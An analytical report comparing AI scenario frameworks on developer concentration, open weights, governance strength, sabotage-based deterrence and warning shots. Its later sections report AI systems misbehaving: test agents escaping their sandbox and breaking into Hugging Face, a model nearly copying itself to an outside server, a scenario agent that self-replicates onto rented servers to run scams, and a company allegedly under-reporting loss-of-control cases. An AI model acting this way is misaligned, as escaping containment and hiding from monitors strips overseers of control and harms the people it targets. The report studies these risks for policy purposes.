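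Compute indicates who could pull ahead in future, while the lead in months shows who is ahead now, at least among published models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A leader that stopped releasing its best systems would seem to lose its lead even if the lead was growing.

### Firms and states

Concentration among states can be high while concentration among firms is low. If five American firms equally shared the 75 per cent of computing power held by the United States, each would have as much as all of China. The effective number of competitors would then be about seven, even with China and the rest of the world counted as one competitor each. A competition authority would consider this market fairly open even though one country dominates it.

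The difference also matters because governments do not fully control the firms. According to Segal, Washington invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk even as the US military was using its Claude model in operations in Iran. Segal thinks the Chinese Communist Party controls China's AI companies much more firmly. Two firms with equally good models could therefore give their governments very different amounts of power.

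The Centre for Future Generations uses separate yes-or-no parameters for the gap between developers and the gap between the US and China. A "clear front-runner" is a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors, and may be a company, a government project or an international consortium. A "narrow US lead" means that the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. If three American companies were level with each other and two years ahead of China, both answers would be "no". The Centre expects a front-runner to have more time for alignment and to be easier for governments to deal with. A wide American lead could reduce the pressure to race.

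The Centre excludes futures with a clear front-runner, a narrow US lead over China (less than a year) and no multilateral safety agreement. This makes sense if the front-runner is American, since a developer a year ahead of all competitors is also a year ahead of China. But an American developer that is behind is also "less than a year ahead", so the rule removes every future in which a Chinese developer leads by a year without such an agreement. This may be a mistake, because the Centre reverses the parameter when it explains the rule, describing it as a US lead of at least a year. Adding a third value for a Chinese lead would solve the problem.

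### RAND's eight futures

The RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight futures. It combines two levels of centralisation in AGI development, several actors or one, with four geopolitical outcomes.

| Outcome | Several actors develop AGI | One actor develops AGI |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
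| Its adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues drafted the scenarios from a review of existing work, then revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. They chose scenarios for potential impact rather than likelihood.

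They conclude that centralisation is a crucial determinant of the geopolitical outcome. Their grid cannot support this conclusion, because the outcome is itself an axis and so all four outcomes appear in both columns. They instead argue that a single developer could give its country a large advantage, while several could lead to shared governance, or to instability if non-state groups become much more powerful. Testing whether centralisation matters as much as they think would require estimating how likely each outcome is in each column.

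The grid is more useful for showing that the United States could fare badly in either column. Centralised development would not necessarily favour the United States, because the one actor could be China, as in Authoritarian Advantage. However, the grid leaves out openness. The "several actors" column could describe a few governments with secret projects or thousands of groups running the same published model, which would require very different defences.

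### Forms of openness

People can get hold of a powerful model in several ways, and they differ most in whether anyone can undo them.

| Form | What spreads | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap access | Use of a model that stays on its owner's computers | Yes, the owner can raise prices, add safeguards or close accounts |
| Open weights | The model itself, which users can run privately and modify | No, though the developer can keep its next model closed |
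| Leaked or stolen weights | The model itself, perhaps only to one government or criminal group | No, and the owner may not know about the theft |
| Stolen research secrets | The ability to build similar models | No, once rivals have learned the method |

Cheap access to AI spreads its benefits but not control over it. Segal warns that companies could cut off weaker states in a dispute over tax or content moderation. The same power lets a company stop a criminal from using its model if it detects the misuse.

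Releasing a model's weights gives other people less than the phrase "open weights" suggests. Mozilla's report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. People can run and adapt these models, but they cannot rebuild them from scratch, so they still depend on the developer for a better version. Some models are also too large for ordinary hardware. Farmers in East Africa can diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a small model that runs offline on a phone, but running Moonshot's Kimi K3 realistically requires a data centre.

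Developers can also change their minds about releasing future models openly. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* (2026), a Japanese article about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, gives examples. OpenAI published GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed and later returned to open weights with gpt-oss. Meta moved from the open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark. A scenario with many open models in 2027 could therefore have no new ones by 2030, although the old ones would still be in circulation.

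Theft can make AI development less concentrated without making anything public. The Centre for Future Generations considered a parameter for whether AI companies can protect their weights and research secrets from thieves outside government. It left this parameter out because it saw it as a cause of other parameters, but noted that theft could let China catch up quickly. If Chinese intelligence alone had a copy of the best American model, more states would have frontier AI, but public access would stay the same.

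Even ordinary access to a model can spread its capability, because a developer can train a weaker model on its answers, a method called distillation. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up accusations that Chinese companies had distilled American models without permission. It hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. Suppliers generally treat unauthorised distillation as a breach of their terms of service, because it is legally unclear whether copyright covers model weights.

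### How far open models lag

Raschka measures an open model's lag as the time from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score to the day the open model's weights became public.

| Open model | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither it nor the older American model had changed. Any single figure for the lag therefore depends partly on how recent the latest releases are.

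Mozilla estimates an average lag of about 4.4 months from METR's time horizons. In its data, the task length that closed models can handle is 1.74 times that of open models and doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag is

$$5.5 \times \log_2 1.74 \approx 4.4 \text{ months}$$

Mozilla also cites Epoch AI's estimate of a lag of about four months, based on an index of many tests. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

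It is less clear whether the gap between open and frontier models is closing. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. If its trends for open and frontier models both continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But if the frontier is doubling every 89 days (about 2.9 months), as METR estimated in January 2026, open models are falling further behind.

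The lag also varies with the task. According to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor came tenth on an index of practical work by AI agents. RedMonk cares more about whether a model is good enough to be useful. It thinks closed models reached that point in November 2025 and open models in April 2026, or July at the latest, a lag of five to eight months.

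Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also think something changed in 2026. They say nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work in 2025, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. They warn against using one fixed set of tests for models from different years, because each test reflects the period when it was designed. An axis for openness could instead specify the lag for a particular kind of work, for example "by December 2030, open models can do the cybersecurity work that the best closed models could do six months earlier".

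### Four combinations of concentration and openness

Crossing concentration with openness gives four possibilities, all of which have at least a partial example in current markets or published scenarios.

| | **The strongest models are closed** | **The strongest models are open** |
|---|---|---|
| **Few developers** | In the UK scenario "Transformation Economy", two American companies lead and open models are about 18 months behind | One state-backed developer leads the world and publishes its weights, much as a few Chinese companies do in today's open-weight market |
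| **Many developers** | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compete with each other but keep their strongest models closed | In the UK scenario "Open Frontier", many companies and countries compete, and open models are nearly as good as closed ones |

Concentrated development could coincide with open release if a government wanted influence more than revenue, even though a leader could earn more by selling access. RedMonk says that nearly all the largest and best open models of 2026 come from China. It says China sees open models as a way to lead the world in AI by 2030 and supports their developers with measures that include an $8 billion state fund. It also reports that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in early July 2026. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most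 to switch models, so Chinese models' share of the whole market is likely to be lower.

In such a future, no foreign government or company could take a published model away from its users. But the leader would still decide what the next model can do, which languages it handles well and whether to publish it. Moonshot has already set tighter licence terms for Kimi K3 than for Kimi K2. A country that had built its public services on the leader's models would be safe from a sudden shutdown but could slowly fall behind.

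### The UK's combined axis

The Government Office for Science combines concentration and openness in one axis, "Distribution and model access". At the low end, a few companies and countries monopolise frontier development, closed models far outperform open ones, and high costs and restricted releases keep the public from using the best systems. The high end is the reverse. Concentrated development with open release would score low on distribution and high on access, so it has no clear place on the axis. None of the five scenarios describes this combination.

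The combined scores are also hard to interpret. Transformation Economy scores 1 and Take-Off scores 2, which suggests that AI is more widely distributed in Take-Off. But in Take-Off the leading American companies have merged their efforts into a partnership with the government, and notable developers have stopped publishing weights. The higher score may reflect that the public gets systems about six months behind the frontier and that China is not far behind. A defence ministry would probably consider Take-Off more concentrated than Transformation Economy.

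"Slow Burn" and "Augmented Growth" both score 3. In Slow Burn, developers compete on price and AI is widely affordable. In Augmented Growth, several American companies lead, but a shortage of computing power limits access to the most capable systems. A British hospital could buy the AI it needs in Slow Burn, but in Augmented Growth it might need the government to reserve computing power for it.

Price can also diverge from the other factors on this axis. The Transformation Economy scenario has the lowest possible score, but AI is affordable for most uses, and an AI worker costs much less than a human one. A labour ministry therefore could not tell from the low score that employers can easily afford to replace staff. Separate scores for the number of developers, the lag of open models and the price of access would show this.

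### Gahntz's four markets

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) replaces both axes with economic ones. One is commoditisation, or how interchangeable AI models become. The other is how much capital a company needs to build a competitive model.

| | **Low capital barriers** | **High capital barriers** |
|---|---|---|
| **Models are interchangeable** | "Generic AI": many companies catch up, and value moves to applications and distribution | "Brent Crude AI": a few rich companies sell nearly identical models, and value moves to infrastructure |
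| **Models are not interchangeable** | "Specialized Frontiers": companies with their own data and industry knowledge lead in particular fields | "Big AI": each generation costs more than the last, and a few companies earn oligopoly profits |

Who profits depends on more than the concentration of developers. Brent Crude AI and Big AI both have few developers, but only in Big AI can they charge much more than their costs. Gahntz argues that only Big AI would justify the very high valuations of frontier AI companies. Businesses that build applications do best when models are cheap and interchangeable, while suppliers of chips and computing power do well in all four futures.

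Openness has an indirect role in this matrix. A good open model makes models more interchangeable by giving customers an alternative, but closed models can also become interchangeable if several companies sell equally good ones. Fortune (2026) expects this convergence to favour companies with strong balance sheets, cheap capital and well-used infrastructure, much as in Brent Crude AI. Cloutier and colleagues say investors worry about the same possibility because it would be disastrous for frontier developers' margins.

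Current evidence places the present somewhere between Brent Crude AI and Big AI. Mozilla reports that the best open model scores three points below the closed leader on a general index and costs 60 per cent as much, which suggests that models are becoming interchangeable. But Anthropic's annualised revenue has passed $65 billion, which indicates that many customers still pay for closed models, and the capital needed to build frontier models remains a high barrier to entry.

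Specialized Frontiers fits its place in the matrix imperfectly, because its general-purpose models are largely interchangeable and only the specialised ones differ. Gahntz considers it Europe's strongest future because of the continent's industrial base. European officials would therefore need to know which parts of their industry have data that general-purpose developers cannot easily obtain.

The matrix is more useful to an economics ministry than to a security ministry, because generic AI could consist of either open models that anyone can modify or cheap closed models whose owners monitor their users. Application developers might make similar profits in both cases, but terrorists would have far more freedom with open models.

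### Limiting power or spreading danger

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) is an early statement of the dispute over openness. He thought the short-term effects of openness were mostly good, but the long-term effects depended on what developers shared. Openness about safety techniques and goals looked beneficial. Sharing code and scientific results could make it harder for a small group to monopolise AI's benefits, but it could also bring rivals so close together that any developer who slowed down for safety would fall behind.

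The Centre for Future Generations expects powerful open-weight models both to limit how far one actor can pull ahead and to greatly increase the chance of large-scale misuse. For its scenarios, however, it kept only futures in which people misuse such models.

Anthropic argues that open models lack adequate safeguards against misuse in fields such as cyberattacks and biotechnology. The Government Office for Science also says that users can easily remove safeguards and that open models are harder to monitor. Critics reply that building a biological or nuclear weapon involves practical obstacles that software cannot remove. This reply is weaker for cyberattacks, where the attacker may need little besides the model. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in its argument.

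Supporters of openness have commercial interests too. The chip maker Nvidia, for example, profits from hardware whichever model people run. After the White House hinted at a ban on Chinese models, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, published a letter against restrictions on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week.

There is also a security case for openness. Outside researchers can examine open models more thoroughly than closed ones, and defenders may need them during an attack. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, the company asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It defended itself with GLM, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. One incident cannot show that openness helps defenders more than attackers, and closed developers could fix this problem by giving trusted defenders special access. But those developers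 would then decide whom to trust, and supporters of openness want to limit that kind of power.

Open weights make it harder for a company that sells models to charge high prices or cut off customers. They do much less to limit the power of whoever owns the data centres, since large models still need data centres to run.

If open models are four months behind closed ones, defenders may have four months to fix the weaknesses that the newest closed models reveal. But a model does not have to be the best to help someone cause serious harm, so each danger eventually spreads. The same lag may also prevent open models from limiting the leader's power if the leader's advantage comes from its newest systems, especially during a fast takeoff. In that case, openness could spread the danger without doing much to prevent one actor from dominating.

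## Governance strength and relations between the great powers

Governments could restrict who builds powerful AI and who gets access to it, but nobody knows whether they will, or whether developers would have to comply. Governance strength is how far rules and institutions can change what AI developers and users do. An axis that simply runs from "weak" to "strong" combines at least four questions:

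- Do rules for frontier AI exist?
- Do they bind the developers that matter?
- Can anyone enforce them in time?
- Do rival states, above all the United States and China, cooperate?

### How the four parts come apart

Rules can exist without binding the most important developers. In the UK scenario "Open Frontier", Western countries regulate AI, but their rules have little influence over the leading Chinese systems. The EU already has a milder version of this problem, because companies elsewhere develop most frontier AI.

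Binding rules can also arrive late. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, points out that the EU's main AI law, the AI Act, took over three years to pass. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 500-fold in three years. The Centre also expects the Act to be hard to amend, and notes that it largely leaves out defence, job losses and concentration of power.

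Once a law is in force, an authority still has to notice a breach and stop it before the developer finishes. Barnett and Scher, in their report for MIRI, apply this condition to states that watch each other's AI projects:

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{respond}} < T_{\text{breakout}}$$

Breakout time is how long it takes to reach a forbidden capability once someone starts trying in earnest. If inspectors need six months to find a secret project and governments need two more to act, any project that takes less than eight months will succeed.

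Strong domestic control of AI can coexist with hostile relations between states. In the UK scenario "Take-Off", the leading American companies have joined a public-private partnership, and China has nationalised its AI sector. Both governments have great power over their developers, but they are in an arms race and treat safety as secondary. Good relations can also coexist with weak domestic rules. Barnett and Scher imagine the United States and China credibly promising not to seek a decisive advantage over each other, then rushing to build superintelligence anyway for economic reasons. This would be an example if neither country regulated its companies.

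### How the UK and CFG sets encode governance

A score of 1 on the Government Office for Science's "Global cooperation" axis means that rivalry over powerful and militarised AI causes fragmentation and conflict. At 5, nations agree on shared standards, but they still compete and use AI for military purposes.

| Scenario | Score | Relations between states | Shared rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 3 | Competition and trade controls, without serious escalation | None described |
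| Open Frontier | 2 | American and Chinese spheres of influence, with conflict in East Asia | None described |
| Augmented Growth | 5 | Continued rivalry | Allies share safety standards, but wider compliance is partial |
| Transformation Economy | 1 | Many countries depend on a few suppliers of AI | None described |
| Take-Off | 1 | An arms race that could escalate by accident | None described |

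The scores do not consistently measure cooperation. Slow Burn's narrative mentions no agreement, but the scenario gets a middling score because good cyber defences keep tensions from escalating. Transformation Economy and Take-Off both get the lowest score, but only Take-Off describes an arms race. The main problem in Transformation Economy is that countries such as the UK have little bargaining power. A government would prepare for that by building up its own AI industry, but in Take-Off it would urgently need ways to prevent an unintended war.

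In Augmented Growth, which has the top score, the countries that share standards are allies, including the EU and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. Their common rules are useful, but they are not evidence that rivals cooperate. These allies also struggle to confirm who is complying, and they increasingly suspect some nations of cheating.

The Centre for Future Generations assesses rivalry and agreement separately. It tests for a race between the US and Chinese governments, and it also has an agreement parameter. This is "yes" if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have a binding framework that restricts the most powerful models. The framework could ban their development or allow it only in designated international companies.

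The Centre wants a global framework because of the "unilateralist's curse". When many actors can each go ahead alone, the one that most underestimates the danger may decide for everyone. Suppose that developing a certain system is a mistake, and that each of ten developers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

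$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

None of the Centre's published rules excludes the combination of rivalry and agreement. This is sensible, because states can sign a treaty and continue to race within its limits or in secret. But the agreement parameter does not cover whether anyone can verify compliance, although the Centre considers the difficulty of verification a fundamental barrier. Satellites can find large data centres but cannot show what software runs inside.

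The threshold of 20 also hides important differences. A complete absence of contact between the United States and China would count as "no", but so would a binding treaty between the two countries alone, even though they have about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Segal's figures.

### MIRI's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher rate each of their four scenarios for four dangers. One is "lock-in", in which harmful conditions become permanent, for instance under a stable global dictatorship.

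| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | low | low | low | medium |
| US National Project | high | low | high | high |
| Light-Touch | high | high | medium | medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | medium | low | high | medium |

The ratings, which are their own judgements, favour the Halt. The Halt's ratings seem to be based on it working, while the high ratings for the National Project reflect the many ways it could fail. A Halt that one country secretly broke could carry a much higher risk of war.

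The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide. The Halt is a moratorium that uses it, perhaps for decades. The Halt would be stable if governments could detect violations and had the will to stop them. Computing power is convenient to monitor because AI chips are easy to count, hard to hide in large numbers, and made by few companies. The United States could pause first and use its lead to negotiate, but if the lead were small, China would have to pause at the same time. Raschka's comparison of published models suggests a lead of about three months, which would leave little time for talks.

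The Halt could fail because of secret data centres, a change of government or better algorithms. Suppose a hidden project needs 24 months to train a forbidden model, and other governments need eight months to find and stop it. If algorithms cut the required compute to a third each year, a project that starts two years later needs less than three months and would finish before governments could stop it. Restricting chips might slow this progress, but governments would probably also have to control research. Barnett and Scher cite the bans on biological weapons and ozone-depleting substances as precedents, but concede that AI offers far greater short-term benefits to anyone who keeps using it.

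In the US National Project scenario, the US government takes charge of domestic AI development and races to build superintelligence. Barnett and Scher base it on proposals by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Proponents hope that a large enough lead would let the United States prevent dangerous projects elsewhere and set the terms of a new international order.

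For the project to succeed, it has to avoid seven kinds of failure:

- China overtakes the United States.
- Dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or hostile states.
- The race leads to war.
- Limits on hardware or software stop progress.
- The AI is misaligned.
- Superintelligence does not give a decisive advantage, for example because nuclear deterrence still works.
- Someone uses the AI to seize power, or political constraints prevent its use.

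Any one of these would prevent the project from reaching its goals. If each had a 10 per cent chance of happening and all were independent, the project would have only a 48 per cent chance of succeeding. The real chances are unknown and the risks are surely related, but the calculation shows that the project could easily fail even if each step is likely to go well. One advantage of the project is that the government would have fewer developers to stop if the project's leaders came to think it was too dangerous.

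In the **Light-Touch** scenario, companies remain in charge, perhaps with government help on security. This is the easiest arrangement to continue, and it alarms China less than a military project would. But Barnett and Scher know of no credible account of how it could last. They expect governments to intervene once AI affects the balance of power. Until then, they expect companies to race and foreign spies to steal the companies' models.

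One proposed way to make Light-Touch safer is defensive acceleration, which means investing heavily in technologies that protect against attack. Barnett and Scher doubt that this would be enough, because biological weapons seem much easier to use than to defend against, and threats of retaliation do not deter suicide terrorists. Their objection is weaker for cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same AI to find and fix weaknesses, as they do in the UK's Slow Burn scenario.

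In the **Threat of Sabotage** scenario, countries keep AI development slow by threatening to interfere with each other's projects. This needs less cooperation than a Halt, but it remains stable only if rivals can detect dangerous projects and stop them before breakout.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The sabotage scenario resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The proposal is named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain a decisive lead through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project, so it has little reason to try.

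The threats form a ladder, from espionage through covert sabotage to open attacks. Barnett and Scher mention cyberattacks, tampering with a model's training and, at the extreme, destroying data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make this ladder clear to each other, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want states to strengthen deterrence in four ways:

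| | A state acts alone | States act together |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning what rivals are doing** | Espionage | Verification |
| **Stopping a dangerous project** | Sabotage | Joint off-switches |

The United States and the Soviet Union also had to maintain nuclear deterrence, and in 1972 they agreed to limit missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. The AI equivalent might be a ban on putting data centres in bunkers or submarines, which Barnett and Scher suggest exploring. The more states rely on verification and joint off-switches, the more MAIM resembles the Off Switch, so the two scenarios could start very differently but end up similar.

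A common criticism is that deterrence works only on people who know about it and believe in it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that, as with nuclear weapons, there may always be someone who does not. It also predicts that deterrence will be temporary, since better chips and algorithms will make dangerous projects easier.

The threats may not be credible either. Barnett and Scher question whether leaders would attack a rival's data centres, which would be a dramatic escalation. They cite past sabotage of nuclear programmes in Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. But Germany was already at war with the Allies, and neither Iran nor North Korea could retaliate against the United States as China could. Sabotage might also become less effective with use, because the victim learns from each attack what to fix.

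AI projects would also need to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. This is difficult because almost every security measure that works against one group also hinders the other.

*Against racing to AGI* does not conclude that states should give up on deterrence. Deterrence could give them more time to solve technical safety problems, and an unrestrained race would increase the risk of escalation. But states would want AI that strongly favours them and polices their rivals, which might encourage the AI to seek power. It is unclear how much this would add to the danger, because states would probably train AI to serve their own interests anyway.

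Deterrence is most plausible while frontier AI still needs huge, visible data centres. If a small group could make an existing model dangerous with modest additional training, rivals might have no warning and nothing obvious to attack.

### Where the world stood in late 2026

The EU has binding rules, and since August 2026 it has had the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. But it has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, which now start in December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

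In the United States, individual states make the laws on audits, and some are not yet in force. New York's RAISE Act, which covers frontier developers, takes effect in January 2027. President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. The Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

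Relations with China improved slightly in the same month. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. The talks could help prevent misunderstandings, but they do not limit what either country builds.

| Part | Evidence in late 2026 | Main weakness |
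|---|---|---|
| Rules exist | The AI Act, US state laws and the White House accord | They differ by place and cover different things |
| Rules bind | The AI Act and state laws do | The accord does not |
| Enforcement comes in time | The EU's new powers | They are largely untested, and some duties start only in 2027 or 2028 |
| Rivals cooperate | The US-China incident channel and dialogue | Neither limits AI development |

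The existing scales capture little of this mixture. The Centre for Future Generations' agreement parameter was "no" both before and after the September talks. The UK axis could reflect the talks, but it leaves out the EU's power to enforce its own law. Among MIRI's scenarios, Light-Touch fits the United States best, because companies still run AI development, but it fits the EU less well.

A single governance score would also hide changes that offset each other. Suppose a workshop scored the four parts 4, 3, 1 and 2, for an average of 2.5. If the EU then tightened its rules while the United States and China broke off their talks, the second score might rise to 4 and the fourth fall to 1. The average would still be 2.5, although European companies would face stricter rules and the risk of war would be higher.

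If scenario builders have room for only two axes, they can combine the first three parts by using the lowest score instead of the average. A strict law gives little protection if nobody can enforce it in time, so the enforcement score of 1 should determine the result. Relations between rivals need a separate axis because they can vary independently of how strict governance is. Most experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations expect fragmented governance, for example, but the rules in each fragment could be strict or lax, and the states behind them could be friendly or hostile.

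The first axis could be whether, by December 2030, regulators in the main AI-developing countries can stop a dangerous training run within 30 days of its start. The second could be whether the United States and China have agreed to limits on frontier AI that each can verify. A government has far more influence over its own regulators than over a rival, so it would learn more from two separate axes than from one combined axis.

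## Warning shots and public reaction

In a Council on Foreign Relations survey, more than 70 per cent of experts saw a serious accident as the most likely trigger for change in how governments treat AI. Yet none of the twelve scenario sets in the earlier table has an axis for accidents or for public opinion. Scenario builders usually include an accident as an event that moves the story from one path to another.

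It makes sense not to use AI accidents as an axis, because an axis describes the state of the world at a given date, while an accident happens on one day and matters mostly through the response to it. If the axis were whether a serious AI accident happens by 2030, a future in which governments responded with strict licensing would be grouped with one in which they forgot about the accident within months. Accidents also depend on other axes, since they are more likely if AI is capable, hard to align and widely available.

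### What counts as a warning shot

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that could change policy or opinion. Some people count only events that did change minds. A comment on the forum post *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* calls this definition circular, because it amounts to saying that an event will convince people of a risk if it convinces them. The definition also makes it impossible to ask how often warning shots work, since it excludes the ones that fail.

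Another post, *Preparing for a warning shot*, limits the term to public displays of misalignment that do not threaten humanity's survival. By that definition, a terrorist attack planned with the help of an obedient AI system would not be a warning shot, though it might alarm governments more than a misaligned chatbot would.

Unlike an incident, a slow build-up of public opposition has no single date or cause. People may turn against AI because they fear for their jobs, dislike a data centre near their home or distrust AI companies. A government can follow this opposition in polls for years, but it may have only days to respond to an incident.

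Even small incidents can lead to changes in the rules. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) cites a California law that requires bots to identify themselves and opposition to discriminatory algorithms in British visa decisions. These responses dealt with particular uses of AI, but a response to dangerous frontier systems would have to cover much more.

### From incident to lasting change

After an incident happens, five more things have to go right before it brings lasting change. Someone has to detect it, investigators have to attribute it to AI, enough people have to pay attention, someone with power has to act, and the action has to last. If the chances of these steps were 80, 70, 60, 50 and 60 per cent, each assuming that the previous steps had succeeded, the chance of lasting change would be

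$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \approx 0.10$$

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how an incident can easily come to nothing even though no single step is unlikely.

| Step | Chance of success | Chance of lasting change if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 80% | 13% |
| Attribution to AI | 70% | 14% |
| Attention | 60% | 17% |
| Action | 50% | 20% |
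| Action lasts | 60% | 17% |

Action matters most here because it is the least likely step. Making action certain would double the overall chance, while perfect detection would add less than three percentage points. A government in this position would gain more from deciding in advance how to respond than from better monitoring.

Several incidents would give more chances for change. With seven independent incidents, the chance that at least one leads to lasting change would be about 52 per cent. But the incidents probably wouldn't be independent. Whatever made a government ignore the first may make it ignore the next, and people may get used to them.

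Warning shots can be hard to detect. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that organisations define, monitor and report AI incidents inconsistently, which makes cases hard to compare. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), people may also misread a rise in reports as a sign that AI is becoming more dangerous when it is only becoming more common. If the number of users and the number of incidents both double, the risk per user has not changed.

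Governments also need to know when a series of small incidents calls for a response. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), which tests such criteria against real cases, points to EU rules for computer incidents in finance. Those rules add together incidents that share a root cause. An AI regulator could do the same with near misses that each seem too minor to act on.

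*The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* expects warning shots to cause confusion and misattribution by default, because people only recognise a warning if they already understand the danger. There is some evidence that sceptics would be hard to persuade. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study which found that sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent if escalating incidents killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion in damage. However, people could demand strict rules after 100,000 deaths without believing that AI could cause extinction.

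### The Nova breach in CFG's Diplomacy scenario

In its Diplomacy scenario, the Centre for Future Generations assumes that every link holds. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) tells the full story and places the incident in late 2027, about two-thirds of the way to the point where the two endings separate. Before the incident, a developer publishes evidence that one of its models nearly copied itself to an outside server. This alarms researchers, but policymakers find it too hard to grasp.

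The later incident involves Nova, an AI agent that millions of people use. When a user tells it to make fast profits, it copies itself to rented servers and runs scams. A non-profit notices that the scam messages read like Nova's writing. The copies take only about $140,000 before the developer and the US government shut them down. The incident still has a huge effect, because it is easy to understand and many people use the product. The US president asks companies to pause deployment, and governments agree at a summit to pool money for alignment research.

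By mid-2028, development has resumed. In 2029, the United States and China agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models, though both countries can keep developing them internally. The two endings diverge from here:

- In "Licensed Utopia", researchers learn to detect deception inside AI systems, then find a reliable way to prevent it. Dozens of countries sign a treaty that lets licensed companies build advanced AI under inspection.
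- In "Unstable Pause", new AI systems no longer reason in text that people can read, and alignment falls behind. In 2031, both governments start limited projects with powerful research agents, which their generals treat as a race.

Both endings follow the same warning shot, so the breach does not determine whether things go well. They differ mostly because of how difficult alignment turns out to be and who can study the most advanced systems. In Unstable Pause, the ban on releases makes alignment harder because outside researchers can only test older models. A government that restricts public access after an incident should therefore consider exempting trusted researchers.

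### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for material that would help with the test. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish report of a talk by Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, says that up to 700 agents took part. The direct damage was limited. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets.

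**Detection and attribution** worked fairly well. Hugging Face's security team noticed many attacks running in parallel in a way that did not look human. The company disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and according to its technical report, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later.

The number of other incidents the public never heard about is less clear. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His complaint alleges that the company had publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested these claims, and the cases were not necessarily all successful attacks. But if the public learned of only about a third of such cases, the 80 per cent chance of detection in the example would be too high for incidents inside companies.

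People also disagree about what the incident shows. OpenAI presents it as a problem of misaligned AI that every major developer faces. Bonta blames the company's culture, which he says puts growth ahead of safety, and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Wolf argues that defenders need open models. These views lead to more alignment research, stricter liability and fewer restrictions on open weights, respectively.

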